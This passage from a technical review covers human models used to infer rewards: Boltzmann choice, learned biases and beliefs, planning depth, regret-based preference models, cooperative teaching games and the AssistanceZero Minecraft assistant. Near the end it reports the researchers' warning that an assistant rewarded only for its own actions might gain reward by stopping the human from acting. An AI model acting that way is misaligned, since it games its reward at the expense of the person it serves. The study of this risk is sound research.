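Anyone who chose a method by its predictions alone would have picked one whose inferred rewards were almost useless. Steinhardt and Evans described the same problem with the examples of the boring task and the smoker.

### Whether approximate planning costs more than learning gains

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner earned 98.1% and Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%. Their text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but their table lists that figure for the variant that alternates between planner and rewards. Algorithm 2 as they describe it, which adjusts both together, earned 88.5%, but the difference doesn't change their argument.

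An optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn, so this comparison measures only the loss from the approximation, which is about ten points. On average across the twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 gained about ten points over the Boltzmann assumption and more than twenty over the assumption of optimality. The loss is therefore about as large as the first gain and smaller than the second.

Results for the other noise-free demonstrators give the conclusion more support. The exact planner assumed near-optimal choice, so its human model was wrong for the five biased ones. It still earned between 96% and 99% for four of them and 87.5% for the short-sighted one. In each case it did better than Algorithm 1, so an exact calculation with a somewhat wrong human model outperformed an approximate one with a learned model.

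The result reverses with noisy demonstrators. The exact planner earned 8.7% on the Boltzmann demonstrator and averaged 71.9% across all twelve demonstrators, well below Algorithm 1's 89.5%. It probably did worse because it assumed almost no mistakes, so it had to treat random ones as evidence about the reward. The network that assumed optimality did equally badly on the Boltzmann demonstrator, at 8.5%. A fairer test would have given the exact planner the right amount of noise for each demonstrator. Without that test, the results support the conclusion only for people who rarely make random mistakes.

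### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Later work suggests that the loss came from the way Algorithm 1 used the data. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes a network that is trained on examples with known rewards and then takes a policy as input and returns a map of rewards, without modelling the planner. In a rerun of the benchmark with 5,000 training examples, this network came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every kind of demonstrator. The paper conjectures that this is because Algorithm 1 makes errors both when it approximates the planner and when it works backwards through it.

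The direct method can also learn from behaviour that looks nothing like an attempt to reach the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, but the demonstrations only showed it circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace. Scores were based on the arm's average distance from the target, with 0 for its starting distance and 1 for the target itself. After training on 1,280 tasks, the inferred rewards led to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored below zero because they moved the arm away from the target.

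As the amount of training data grows without limit, the network's answer converges to the average of the reward functions that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how probable each one is given the training examples. The examples therefore supply both the human model and the prior. They must come from people who behave like those the machine will later observe. If someone pointed directly at the target, a network trained on the circling demonstrations would probably send the arm to the opposite side.

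Small errors in the inferred reward can also do a lot of harm, because the machine then looks for whatever behaviour scores highest under that reward. In a harder task, where the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, inferring the reward scored 0.02 with only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each. Predicting the correct actions directly scored 0.70 with the same number of tasks and labels. But only an inferred reward lets the machine plan again if the environment changes.

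All the known rewards in these tests came from a simulator. To use the method with people, researchers would need many tasks in which they already know what people want.

*GRAIL* (2026) replaces known rewards with a list of possible goals. It learns to imitate how someone pursues each goal, then checks which learned policy best matches a new route. In one test on a small grid, a simulated walker always took the same route to each goal, even when several were equally short. Methods that compare routes by their value cannot use this habit, because equally short routes have the same value. After ten demonstrations for each of two goals, GRAIL identified the walker's goal every time from 20–40% of the route. It assumes that the list of goals is complete and that the walker's habits stay the same.

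### Learning false beliefs about how the world works

Other researchers write most of the planner by hand and learn only one part of it. Banerjee and colleagues learned the part that models attention. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, learn how far ahead people plan, using data from human participants.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learn a person's mistaken beliefs about what their actions will do. They assume that the person follows the Boltzmann model with soft values, but plans with believed transition probabilities T̃ instead of the real ones:

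Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The observer knows the reward function R in a set of training tasks and looks for the T̃ that makes the person's actions most probable. The observer can then use T̃ to infer unknown rewards in new tasks, provided the person's beliefs stay the same from one task to the next.

A single training task is not enough, because any behaviour in it would fit a person who believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because the same beliefs must explain the person's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T̃ to outcomes that some action could really produce, as if the person had only mixed up the controls. This helped when the person made the same mistake everywhere, but not reliably when the mistake varied from place to place.

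Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated people who had mixed up the controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL failed to learn what these people wanted because it assumed that they knew what each button did. When given the learned beliefs, the same algorithm recovered accurate rewards. Another method, which estimated the rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the learned beliefs. Reddy and colleagues say that their own algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

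In another simulation, a person steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, and so kept overshooting the target. The algorithm correctly learned that this person expected each key press to set the point's speed, when it only added to or subtracted from its current speed.

Reddy and colleagues also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The players' actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers built an assistant that used these beliefs to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With its help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

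This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that it had learned what the players believed. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier for anyone. The assistant also did not infer the players' reward function. The method requires assuming that the observer knows how the environment really works, and in continuous tasks Reddy and colleagues described the beliefs with at most seven numbers.

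### Learning how quickly someone forgets

People may also act on false beliefs because they have forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a walker in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object that shows which of the two arms leads to the reward. At every step, the walker loses each memory of seeing the object with probability θ. It updates its beliefs correctly from the memories that remain, and takes its forgetfulness into account when planning.

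With perfect memory, the walker glances at the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, the memory of a single sighting survives three steps only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, so the walker stays to look at the object more often. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, looking is pointless, so it guesses. An observer who assumed perfect memory would struggle to explain some of this behaviour.

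Zhu and colleagues infer θ while the walker is moving. Their program keeps a set of candidate values and simulates many possible states of memory for each. After every action, it gives more weight to the candidates under which that action was likely. Different values can produce similar behaviour, so in one run with a true value of 0.4, the program did not clearly separate 0.4 from 0.6 at first, but it later settled on 0.4. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100.

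They then used the estimates in a simulated assistant that had the reward's location and received a small penalty for reminding the walker of the object and a larger one for suggesting a move. The assistant learned not to intervene when walkers had good memories, to give more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful walkers, and to rely more on suggestions when a walker would forget a reminder almost immediately.

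These results depend on a lot of prior knowledge. The program was given the layout of the maze, the way memories disappear, the reward, and a policy calculated in advance for each of eleven possible values of θ, which always included the true one. Only θ and the current state of the walker's memory were unknown. If the reward had been unknown too, a walker's return to the room could have been explained either by forgetting the object or by liking the room.

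## Studies of people: which model fits their behaviour

The simulated people in the last two sections made only the mistakes researchers programmed into them, but studies of real people can show which mistakes are common. Most of the studies below assign participants a goal, usually a score in a simple game, and treat that goal as the participants' reward function.

Researchers can then run a prediction test, which measures how well a human model predicts actions that were not used to fit it. Or they can run a recovery test, in which they infer a reward function from the participants' behaviour without using the score, then compare it with the score. Only a recovery test shows directly whether the inferred reward is right. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the method that predicted actions best inferred rewards that were almost useless. Hong and colleagues ran a recovery test with ten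 Lunar Lander players, but only one number was unknown.

Studies here again usually measure prediction by log loss, now based on the probability the model gave to each of the person's actions and averaged over all of them. Guessing evenly gives a log loss of 0.69 with two options and 1.61 with five.

### People who repeat their mistakes

Under the Boltzmann model, each mistake is independent of the last. Suppose the observer knows that the office worker's Q-values are 2.6 for noodles and 2 for the canteen, and that β is 1. The chance of a canteen lunch is then 35% every day, even after four canteen lunches in a row, when most people would expect a fifth.

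Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential to whole policies instead of actions or trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The person picks one policy and keeps to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but if the chosen policy has a flaw, the person will repeat it. Past actions therefore help to predict the next one:

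P(a | s, past actions) = ∫ π(a | s) × p(π | past actions) dπ

For the worker, a policy is a single number, the probability of choosing the canteen. Suppose β is 1, J is the expected reward of one lunch, and all policies would be equally likely if rewards had no effect. Then the chance of a canteen lunch is 45% on the first day and 82% after four canteen lunches.

In a larger task, a policy must give action probabilities for every state, so there are too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn a state and 1,000 random numbers into action probabilities, so that each set of random numbers gives a different policy. The training favoured policies that scored well and differed from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained another network on these games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.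 This required the game's rules and scoring, but no human data.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution's predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each recording lasted about three minutes and used one of three kitchen layouts. For comparison, they also tested the Boltzmann model, a program trained to play as well as possible with a copy of itself, and a network trained to imitate other people's recorded games. The Boltzmann model and the self-trained program predicted no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The policy distribution predicted nearly as well as the imitation network, which needed much more human data.

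The Boltzmann model failed less badly than its results suggest. Most of the players' actions were "stay", or doing nothing for a moment, so a model could score well by predicting "stay" nearly all the time. A version of the policy distribution without information about rewards did this and at first seemed to rival the best models. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, this version predicted poorly. The Boltzmann model improved but remained behind the full policy distribution and the imitation network. They had also fixed β at 10, because lower values led to almost no reward in the game. An observer who fitted β to the players could have matched random guessing by setting it to 0.

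Laidlaw and Dragan also trained simulated cooking partners on each human model and paired them with a program that imitated people. Partners trained on the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained on the Boltzmann model, but no people took part in this test.

They did not test reward inference, though they expect better predictions to improve it. The ten lunches from the start of the report show how the inference would change. The plain Boltzmann model with β = 1 gave odds of 403 to 1 in favour of the canteen, but the policy distribution with the same β gives only 1.6 to 1. More lunches in the same proportion would never raise the odds above about 1.8 to 1, because the worker's policy counts as a single choice and more lunches only help the observer identify it more exactly.

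This caution is sensible if the worker has a habit. It also means that an observer who uses the policy distribution must see the worker in different situations to learn much about what the worker wants.

### How far ahead people look

People may also make consistent mistakes because they consider only the next few moments. In the 2026 work on foresight mentioned in the last section, Kim and colleagues let the planning depth change with the situation. They used recordings of people playing two simple traffic games:

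- In the first, 52 people used a keyboard to cross roads within 30 seconds. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points for being hit by a car.
- In the second, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. Their score grew with the square of their speed, and crashes cost points.

For each participant, Kim and colleagues trained four planners that shared one inferred reward function. A planner with depth h adds up the rewards of the next h steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing roads, and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for driving. Another network then learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation:

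P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) × π_h(a | s)

Near a car, the weight moved towards shallower planners in the crossing game and towards deeper ones on the highway.

Kim and colleagues tested the predictions on road layouts and traffic scenarios they had left out of training. They measured accuracy as the share of moments at which the model's most probable action was the one the person took. The standard method in the comparison assumes Boltzmann choice with soft values and unlimited foresight.

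| Model | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: log loss | Highway: accuracy | Highway: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 0.549 | 15.7 | 0.629 | 4.4 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 2.1 | 0.654 | 2.7 |
| Depths weighted once per episode | 0.617 | 1.7 | 0.675 | 1.7 |
| Depths weighted by situation | 0.647 | 1.6 | 0.718 | 1.5 |
| Imitation without a reward function | 0.689 | 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.6 |

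Varying the depth clearly improved on the standard method, but part of the gain came simply from combining several planners. In one of the highway runs, the standard method reached an accuracy of 0.624. Combining the four planners in fixed proportions raised this to 0.694, and letting the proportions depend on the situation raised it to 0.720. Adapting to the situation accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement in that run.

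The highway accuracies are also low compared with a simple baseline. Participants did nothing at 79.4% of the test moments, so always predicting "do nothing" would have had an accuracy of 0.794, compared with the new model's 0.718. Ignoring the road and giving each of the five actions its overall frequency as its probability would also have done better on log loss, at about 0.77, half that of the new model. The standard method's log loss was much worse than if it had given all five actions equal probability, because it often gave a high probability to the wrong action.

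The new model matched people's overall success rate more closely. Participants succeeded in 52% of the test crossings. Simulated pedestrians had a success rate 27 percentage points higher than participants when they followed the standard model, and 8 points higher when they followed the new one.

The new method predicted behaviour better than the standard one but inferred much the same rewards. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly below the correlations between two training runs of the new method (about 0.80 and 0.87). Kim and colleagues use the inferred rewards only to describe each person within one game, and do not treat them as the participants' true rewards.

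It is also uncertain whether the inferred depth measures real foresight. In the highway game, people who described themselves as more impulsive showed a larger change in inferred depth near other cars, after adjustment for game score (p = 0.003). However, this measure did not reproduce well between training runs, and the corresponding result in the crossing game was weaker (p = 0.08). Kim and colleagues suggest testing foresight more directly by putting people under time pressure and seeing whether their inferred depth changes.

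### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Someone may be less careful when showing a robot what to do than when comparing two options. Ghosal and colleagues point out that researchers often ignore this and use one β, typically 1, for every kind of feedback.

Suppose the office worker goes to the canteen in a great hurry, giving a demonstration with a β of 0.1. Later, with time to think and a β of 10, the worker compares the two lunches and picks noodles. The observer considers the same hypotheses as before, that the canteen is better by 1 or that noodles are better by 1. If the observer assumes a default β of 1 for both kinds of feedback, the demonstration and the comparison cancel out. With the correct βs, the demonstration favours the canteen by only 1.1 to 1 and the comparison favours noodles by about 22,000 to 1.

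The default can also make a machine request the wrong kind of feedback. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much a machine could expect to learn from each kind of feedback if the person had the same β for all of them. Demonstrations were the most informative at high values of β, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low ones. A careless demonstrator can choose among many routes, most of which may reveal little. In a comparison, the machine can offer two routes chosen to distinguish between the reward functions it is considering. A machine that overestimates how carefully people demonstrate may therefore ask for demonstrations when it should offer comparisons.

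Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to fit β on tasks with known rewards, as they did in their simulations with a single bias. When simulated people were both short-sighted and inclined to judge a route by its best moment, fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. An observer who knew both biases reached 0.05.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a recovery test with seven people. The participants saw how much each of four tile colours was worth on a 10-by-10 grid, and knew that reaching a corner earned a large bonus. For each of five reward functions, they gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons. The researchers fitted β to the feedback on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth.

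Fitting β instead of using the default of 1 significantly improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost optimally. The benefit was especially large when the machine chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001).

Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant did not press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. They also gave all their demonstrations first, so they had more practice before the comparisons. The fitted βs therefore depend on the controls and the order of the tasks as well as on the people. The study shows that a default β can do harm, but seven participants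 are too few to show which values would suit other people or tasks.

The method also requires people to adopt a reward function that researchers give them. Ghosal and colleagues call this assuming that researchers can "incept" the reward function into a person's head. A β measured this way might not apply when people pursue their own goals, which may matter more to them than the colours of tiles.

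### Whether people compare rewards or decisions

Researchers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual human model is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the total reward within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They call their measure regret, but it differs from the regret in earlier sections, which measured the cost of a wrongly inferred reward function. Here, regret is the reward lost by taking the actions in the clip instead of the best ones:

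regret(clip) = Σ_t (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t))

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

V(s) is the value of the best action in state s. Suppose a traveller gets a reward of −1 for every step until they reach a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the traveller has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

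The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car that speeds towards a wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, and another of a car that avoids a crash by scraping along the wall. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, because the first car's driver has made a terrible decision.

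The regret model also makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task, and that they ignore luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, but someone who sees the win may well prefer that clip.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The final dataset had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The log loss was 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

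The regret model clearly did better than the usual one, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model's log loss of 0.57 is what a model would get by giving a probability of 57% to every answer people chose. For the usual model, the equivalent probability is 54%.

Knox and colleagues also divided the comparisons into groups, used each model to infer a reward function from each group, and measured how well a vehicle that followed it would do under the real rules. With about 180 comparisons or more per group, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the usual model, which did worse than random driving without them.

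Under the usual model, a constant added to the reward for every step can't be inferred from comparisons between clips of equal length. If each step added 1 instead of subtracting 1, the difference in total reward between any two such clips would stay the same, but the best policy would be to keep driving forever. The regret model avoids this problem because regret changes when the reward for every step changes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model identify the best policies.

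*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge clips by regret but the observer assumes that they judge by total reward. The observer then learns how much worse each action is than the best one and mistakes this for the action's reward. In the lunch example, the observer would assign a reward of −0.6 to going to the canteen and 0 to crossing the park. If the noodle bar moved next door, noodles would be better by 2, but an observer who kept the old rewards would still put the difference at 0.6.

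How people compare clips also depends on what researchers show and teach them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed 39 people the total reward of each clip, 43 people its regret and 42 people neither. They did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but seeing either number moved people's answers towards the model based on it (p < 0.01).

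In real use, nobody could display these numbers, because the reward function would be unknown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also trained people to judge clips by total reward or by regret, with ten people in each group. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than an untrained group. Training in regret also led to better inferred rewards. Training in total reward did not, and the rewards inferred from that group's answers led to comparatively poor driving. A closer fit to the human model is therefore not enough if people's answers contain too little information about the reward.

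When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a spaceship game, only the training in total reward still had an effect. They suspect that calculating regret while learning another game was too tiring. The regret model's better fit in the original study may therefore hold only for people who know the task well. The distinction between regret and total reward also matters much less for most language-model training, where people compare single responses.

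### What small tasks leave out

In these studies, the plain Boltzmann model did best when people had only two options and plenty of time. With a default β of 1, it was good enough for the comparisons in Ghosal and colleagues' study, and with enough data it led to nearly optimal driving in the delivery game. It did badly when people had to act quickly over many steps, as in the soup kitchen and the traffic games. Time pressure may not be the only reason, because the fast games also required more planning and gave people more chances to repeat a mistake.

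All the tasks were simple enough for researchers to write down the rules and train a program to play well, and several of the improved models depend on this. To calculate a clip's regret, for example, an observer has to know the best actions under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues could approximate these on a small grid, but nobody can do so for a career or a medical treatment.

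The recovery tests also had few unknowns. Ghosal and colleagues had to infer only the relative values of four colours, and the delivery game had only a few road surfaces and objects. Knowing in advance which features matter solves much of the problem. If participants had cared about something else, such as finishing early or taking an interesting route, the resulting choices would have counted as errors.

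Some researchers also excluded the people whose behaviour was hardest to explain. Kim and colleagues excluded six people from the crossing game because of very low scores in the game or very high scores on a depression questionnaire. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who did poorly on questions about the rules or preferred a clip in which the vehicle hit a sheep. They took this preference as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention, which is reasonable when everyone has been told that hitting a sheep cost $50. A machine learning someone's own preferences has no such rule to check against, so it cannot easily distinguish a misunderstanding from an unusual preference.

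## Tests of cooperative inference in simulation and with people

In the paperclips game, teaching raised the average total by less than half a percent. Teaching can matter much more in larger tasks, where one demonstration has to convey several preferences. But a robot that expects people to teach benefits from that expectation only if they do.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a grid game. A simulated human steers the robot for the first half, and the robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of each square depends on its distance from a few known points, each with a weight between −1 and 1 that only the human knows. The robot infers the weights with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

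An expert demonstrator heads for the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator knows how the robot learns and picks the route τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here θ is the list of weights, and φ(τ) measures how much of the route lies near each point. φ_θ is the average φ(τ) the robot would expect if θ were true. The formula rewards a good route but penalises one that would mislead the robot, and η sets the size of the penalty. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert visited one and the teacher visited both.

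Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and ran the test with 3 points and with 10. Teaching led to lower regret than expert demonstrations, and both the inferred rewards and the behaviour predicted from them were closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001 for each measure). However, the conditions favoured teaching because the simulated human knew exactly which algorithm the robot used.

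Regret also depended on the β that the robot assumed, and was lowest at an intermediate value. To see why, suppose two spots are worth 1 and x, and the robot expects the human to divide their time between them according to the Boltzmann formula. At β = 0, it expects an even split whatever x is. At β = 50, it expects the human to spend less than 1% of the time at the second spot, whether x is 0.5 or 0.9. At either value of β, the human has no good way to communicate x. At β = 2, the robot expects 27% if x is 0.5 and 45% if x is 0.9, so the human can communicate x by dividing their time accordingly. Although the simulated teacher did not make random mistakes, assuming some noise helped because it gave the teacher more ways to express a preference.

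### Cooking with a robot

Malik and colleagues' faster method made larger games solvable. In their cooking task, the standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while theirs solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds. One game they solved had roughly 10 billion states.

In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or wait. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn may start with an ingredient that both recipes share, so the robot can't tell which one the human wants. In the CIRL solution, the human prepares tomatoes to signal soup and waits to signal a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would have no reason to wait, but the two players can still finish the sandwich because it takes three units and they can prepare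 four in two rounds.

With three ingredients, pairs that followed the CIRL solution always made the right recipe, while pairs that used IRL failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then used a game with four recipes to pair simulated humans with robots that had the wrong model of the human. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe.

| Simulated human | Robot expects teaching without errors | Robot expects teaching with errors | Robot expects no teaching and no errors | Robot expects no teaching, with errors |
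|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never errs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, sometimes errs | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Does not teach, never errs | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Does not teach, sometimes errs | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's expectations. A robot that expected neither teaching nor errors did perfectly with a human who taught. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. In theory, for example, when the human makes no errors and doesn't teach, the robot that expects exactly this behaviour should do at least as well as any other.

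Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot, choosing from two to five recipes. The CIRL robot did significantly better with five recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the CIRL robot. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

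This suggests that people do teach, at least in a task with two rounds. But the researchers had told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer", which may have encouraged teaching and influenced the ratings. Each participant also tried each number of recipes only once with each robot, so the result for five recipes rests on twelve attempts per robot.

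### Which mistake is safer

A robot can wrongly assume that a person is teaching it, or wrongly assume that they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares these two mistakes. A literal human simply pursues the goal, and a literal robot assumes that people do this. A pedagogic human chooses actions that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people choose actions this way.

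Suppose a robot must work out whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with even odds. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 67%, and a pedagogic robot puts it at 100%.

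If the human is pedagogic and the robot literal, the robot is less sure than it could be. If the human is literal and the robot pedagogic, the robot wrongly becomes certain that grass is not allowed whenever grass is allowed and the human happens to take the pavement, which is a quarter of the time. Watching more cannot correct the error, because the robot has already ruled out the truth.

Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games in which both players receive the same payoff U:

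U(pedagogic human, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pedagogic robot)

Each inequality follows from a definition:

- The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for the pedagogic human, so a literal robot cannot do better with that human.
- The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, since that is the purpose of teaching.
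- The literal robot is the best possible partner for the literal human, so a pedagogic robot cannot do better with that human.

The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. The ranking doesn't show which robot does better on average, because it doesn't compare the pedagogic robot's gain when people teach with its loss when they don't. A designer who is confident that users will teach could still prefer a pedagogic robot.

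For their test with people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and others had collected from 60 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration and then cross a different grid. Those with a learner were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

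The literal robot inferred the right reward function more often than the pedagogic robot, even from people who were trying to teach, though in that case the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. It did better than the literal robot in simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

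Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of these participants. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

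Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted people much better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can even make inference worse. Three people want A, and two of them do x and one does y. Six people want B, and two of them do y and four do z. One model has exactly these frequencies. The other is wrong because it swaps the frequencies of y and z among people who want B. Only y is ambiguous. If the robot starts with a prior that A and B are equally likely, the accurate model gives B a probability of 50% after y, and the wrong model gives 67%, which is the true share of people doing y who want B. The wrong model leads to a better inference here because its error compensates for the wrong prior. If the prior correctly made B twice as likely as A, the accurate model would give 67% and the wrong one 80%.

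The participants in this study thought they were teaching another person. They might teach a machine differently, especially after seeing what mistakes it tended to make.

### One round of mutual reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac nevertheless argue for a robot that expects people to signal, because it gives people more control. Their robot interprets people as if they were planning for how a slightly error-prone literal robot would respond.

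The algorithm first checks the theorem's two conditions, that every goal has its own signals and that signalling does not reduce the reward, and stops if either fails. Its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. It does not cover games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method without human participants, by calculating what the robot would believe in their block-building example for many starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. Their formulas show that the result depends heavily on the β that the robot assumes for the human. Suppose the imagined literal robot has a β of 1, and the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 20%. A block beside the stack then makes that shape the more likely one only if the assumed β is above about 2.7. If the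 initial probability is 1%, the assumed β has to be above about 270.

The threshold rises because an imagined robot that is almost sure of the second shape responds almost identically to either block. Each correct block is worth 1, but someone who wants the second shape then gains only 0.017 by starting on top. The actual robot can treat a block beside the stack as a clear signal for the first shape only if it assumes that people never overlook such a small advantage. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming perfectly rational players.

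### Building houses in Minecraft

In the navigation task, the goal was a list of at most ten weights, and the other games had only a few possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, but only the human can see the plan of the house. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the game has ten block types (including air) and over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. The houses came from a collection built by participants in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of them for testing.

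Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model and trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. This failed because an assistant that doesn't yet know the plan usually places blocks wrongly, so it soon learned to do almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7% of the house. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant might gain reward by stopping the human from acting.

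AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rewards and the next state, but here the rewards depend on the hidden plan and the next state depends on the human. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
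- the probability of each human action
- promising actions for the assistant
- the total reward to expect from the current situation.

Before acting, the program simulates many possible futures. In each, it picks an assistant action that has a high estimated value or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans. If the network gives a 70% probability that the plan has a plank in an empty location, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the program updates the values of the actions that led there. After each batch of games, the researchers train the network to predict the true plans, the human's actions, the later rewards and the choices the search made.

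With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The human's placements and removals fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search. A version without memory of past actions did not help, as expected, since those actions are the only evidence about the plan.

### Which human model trained the best assistant

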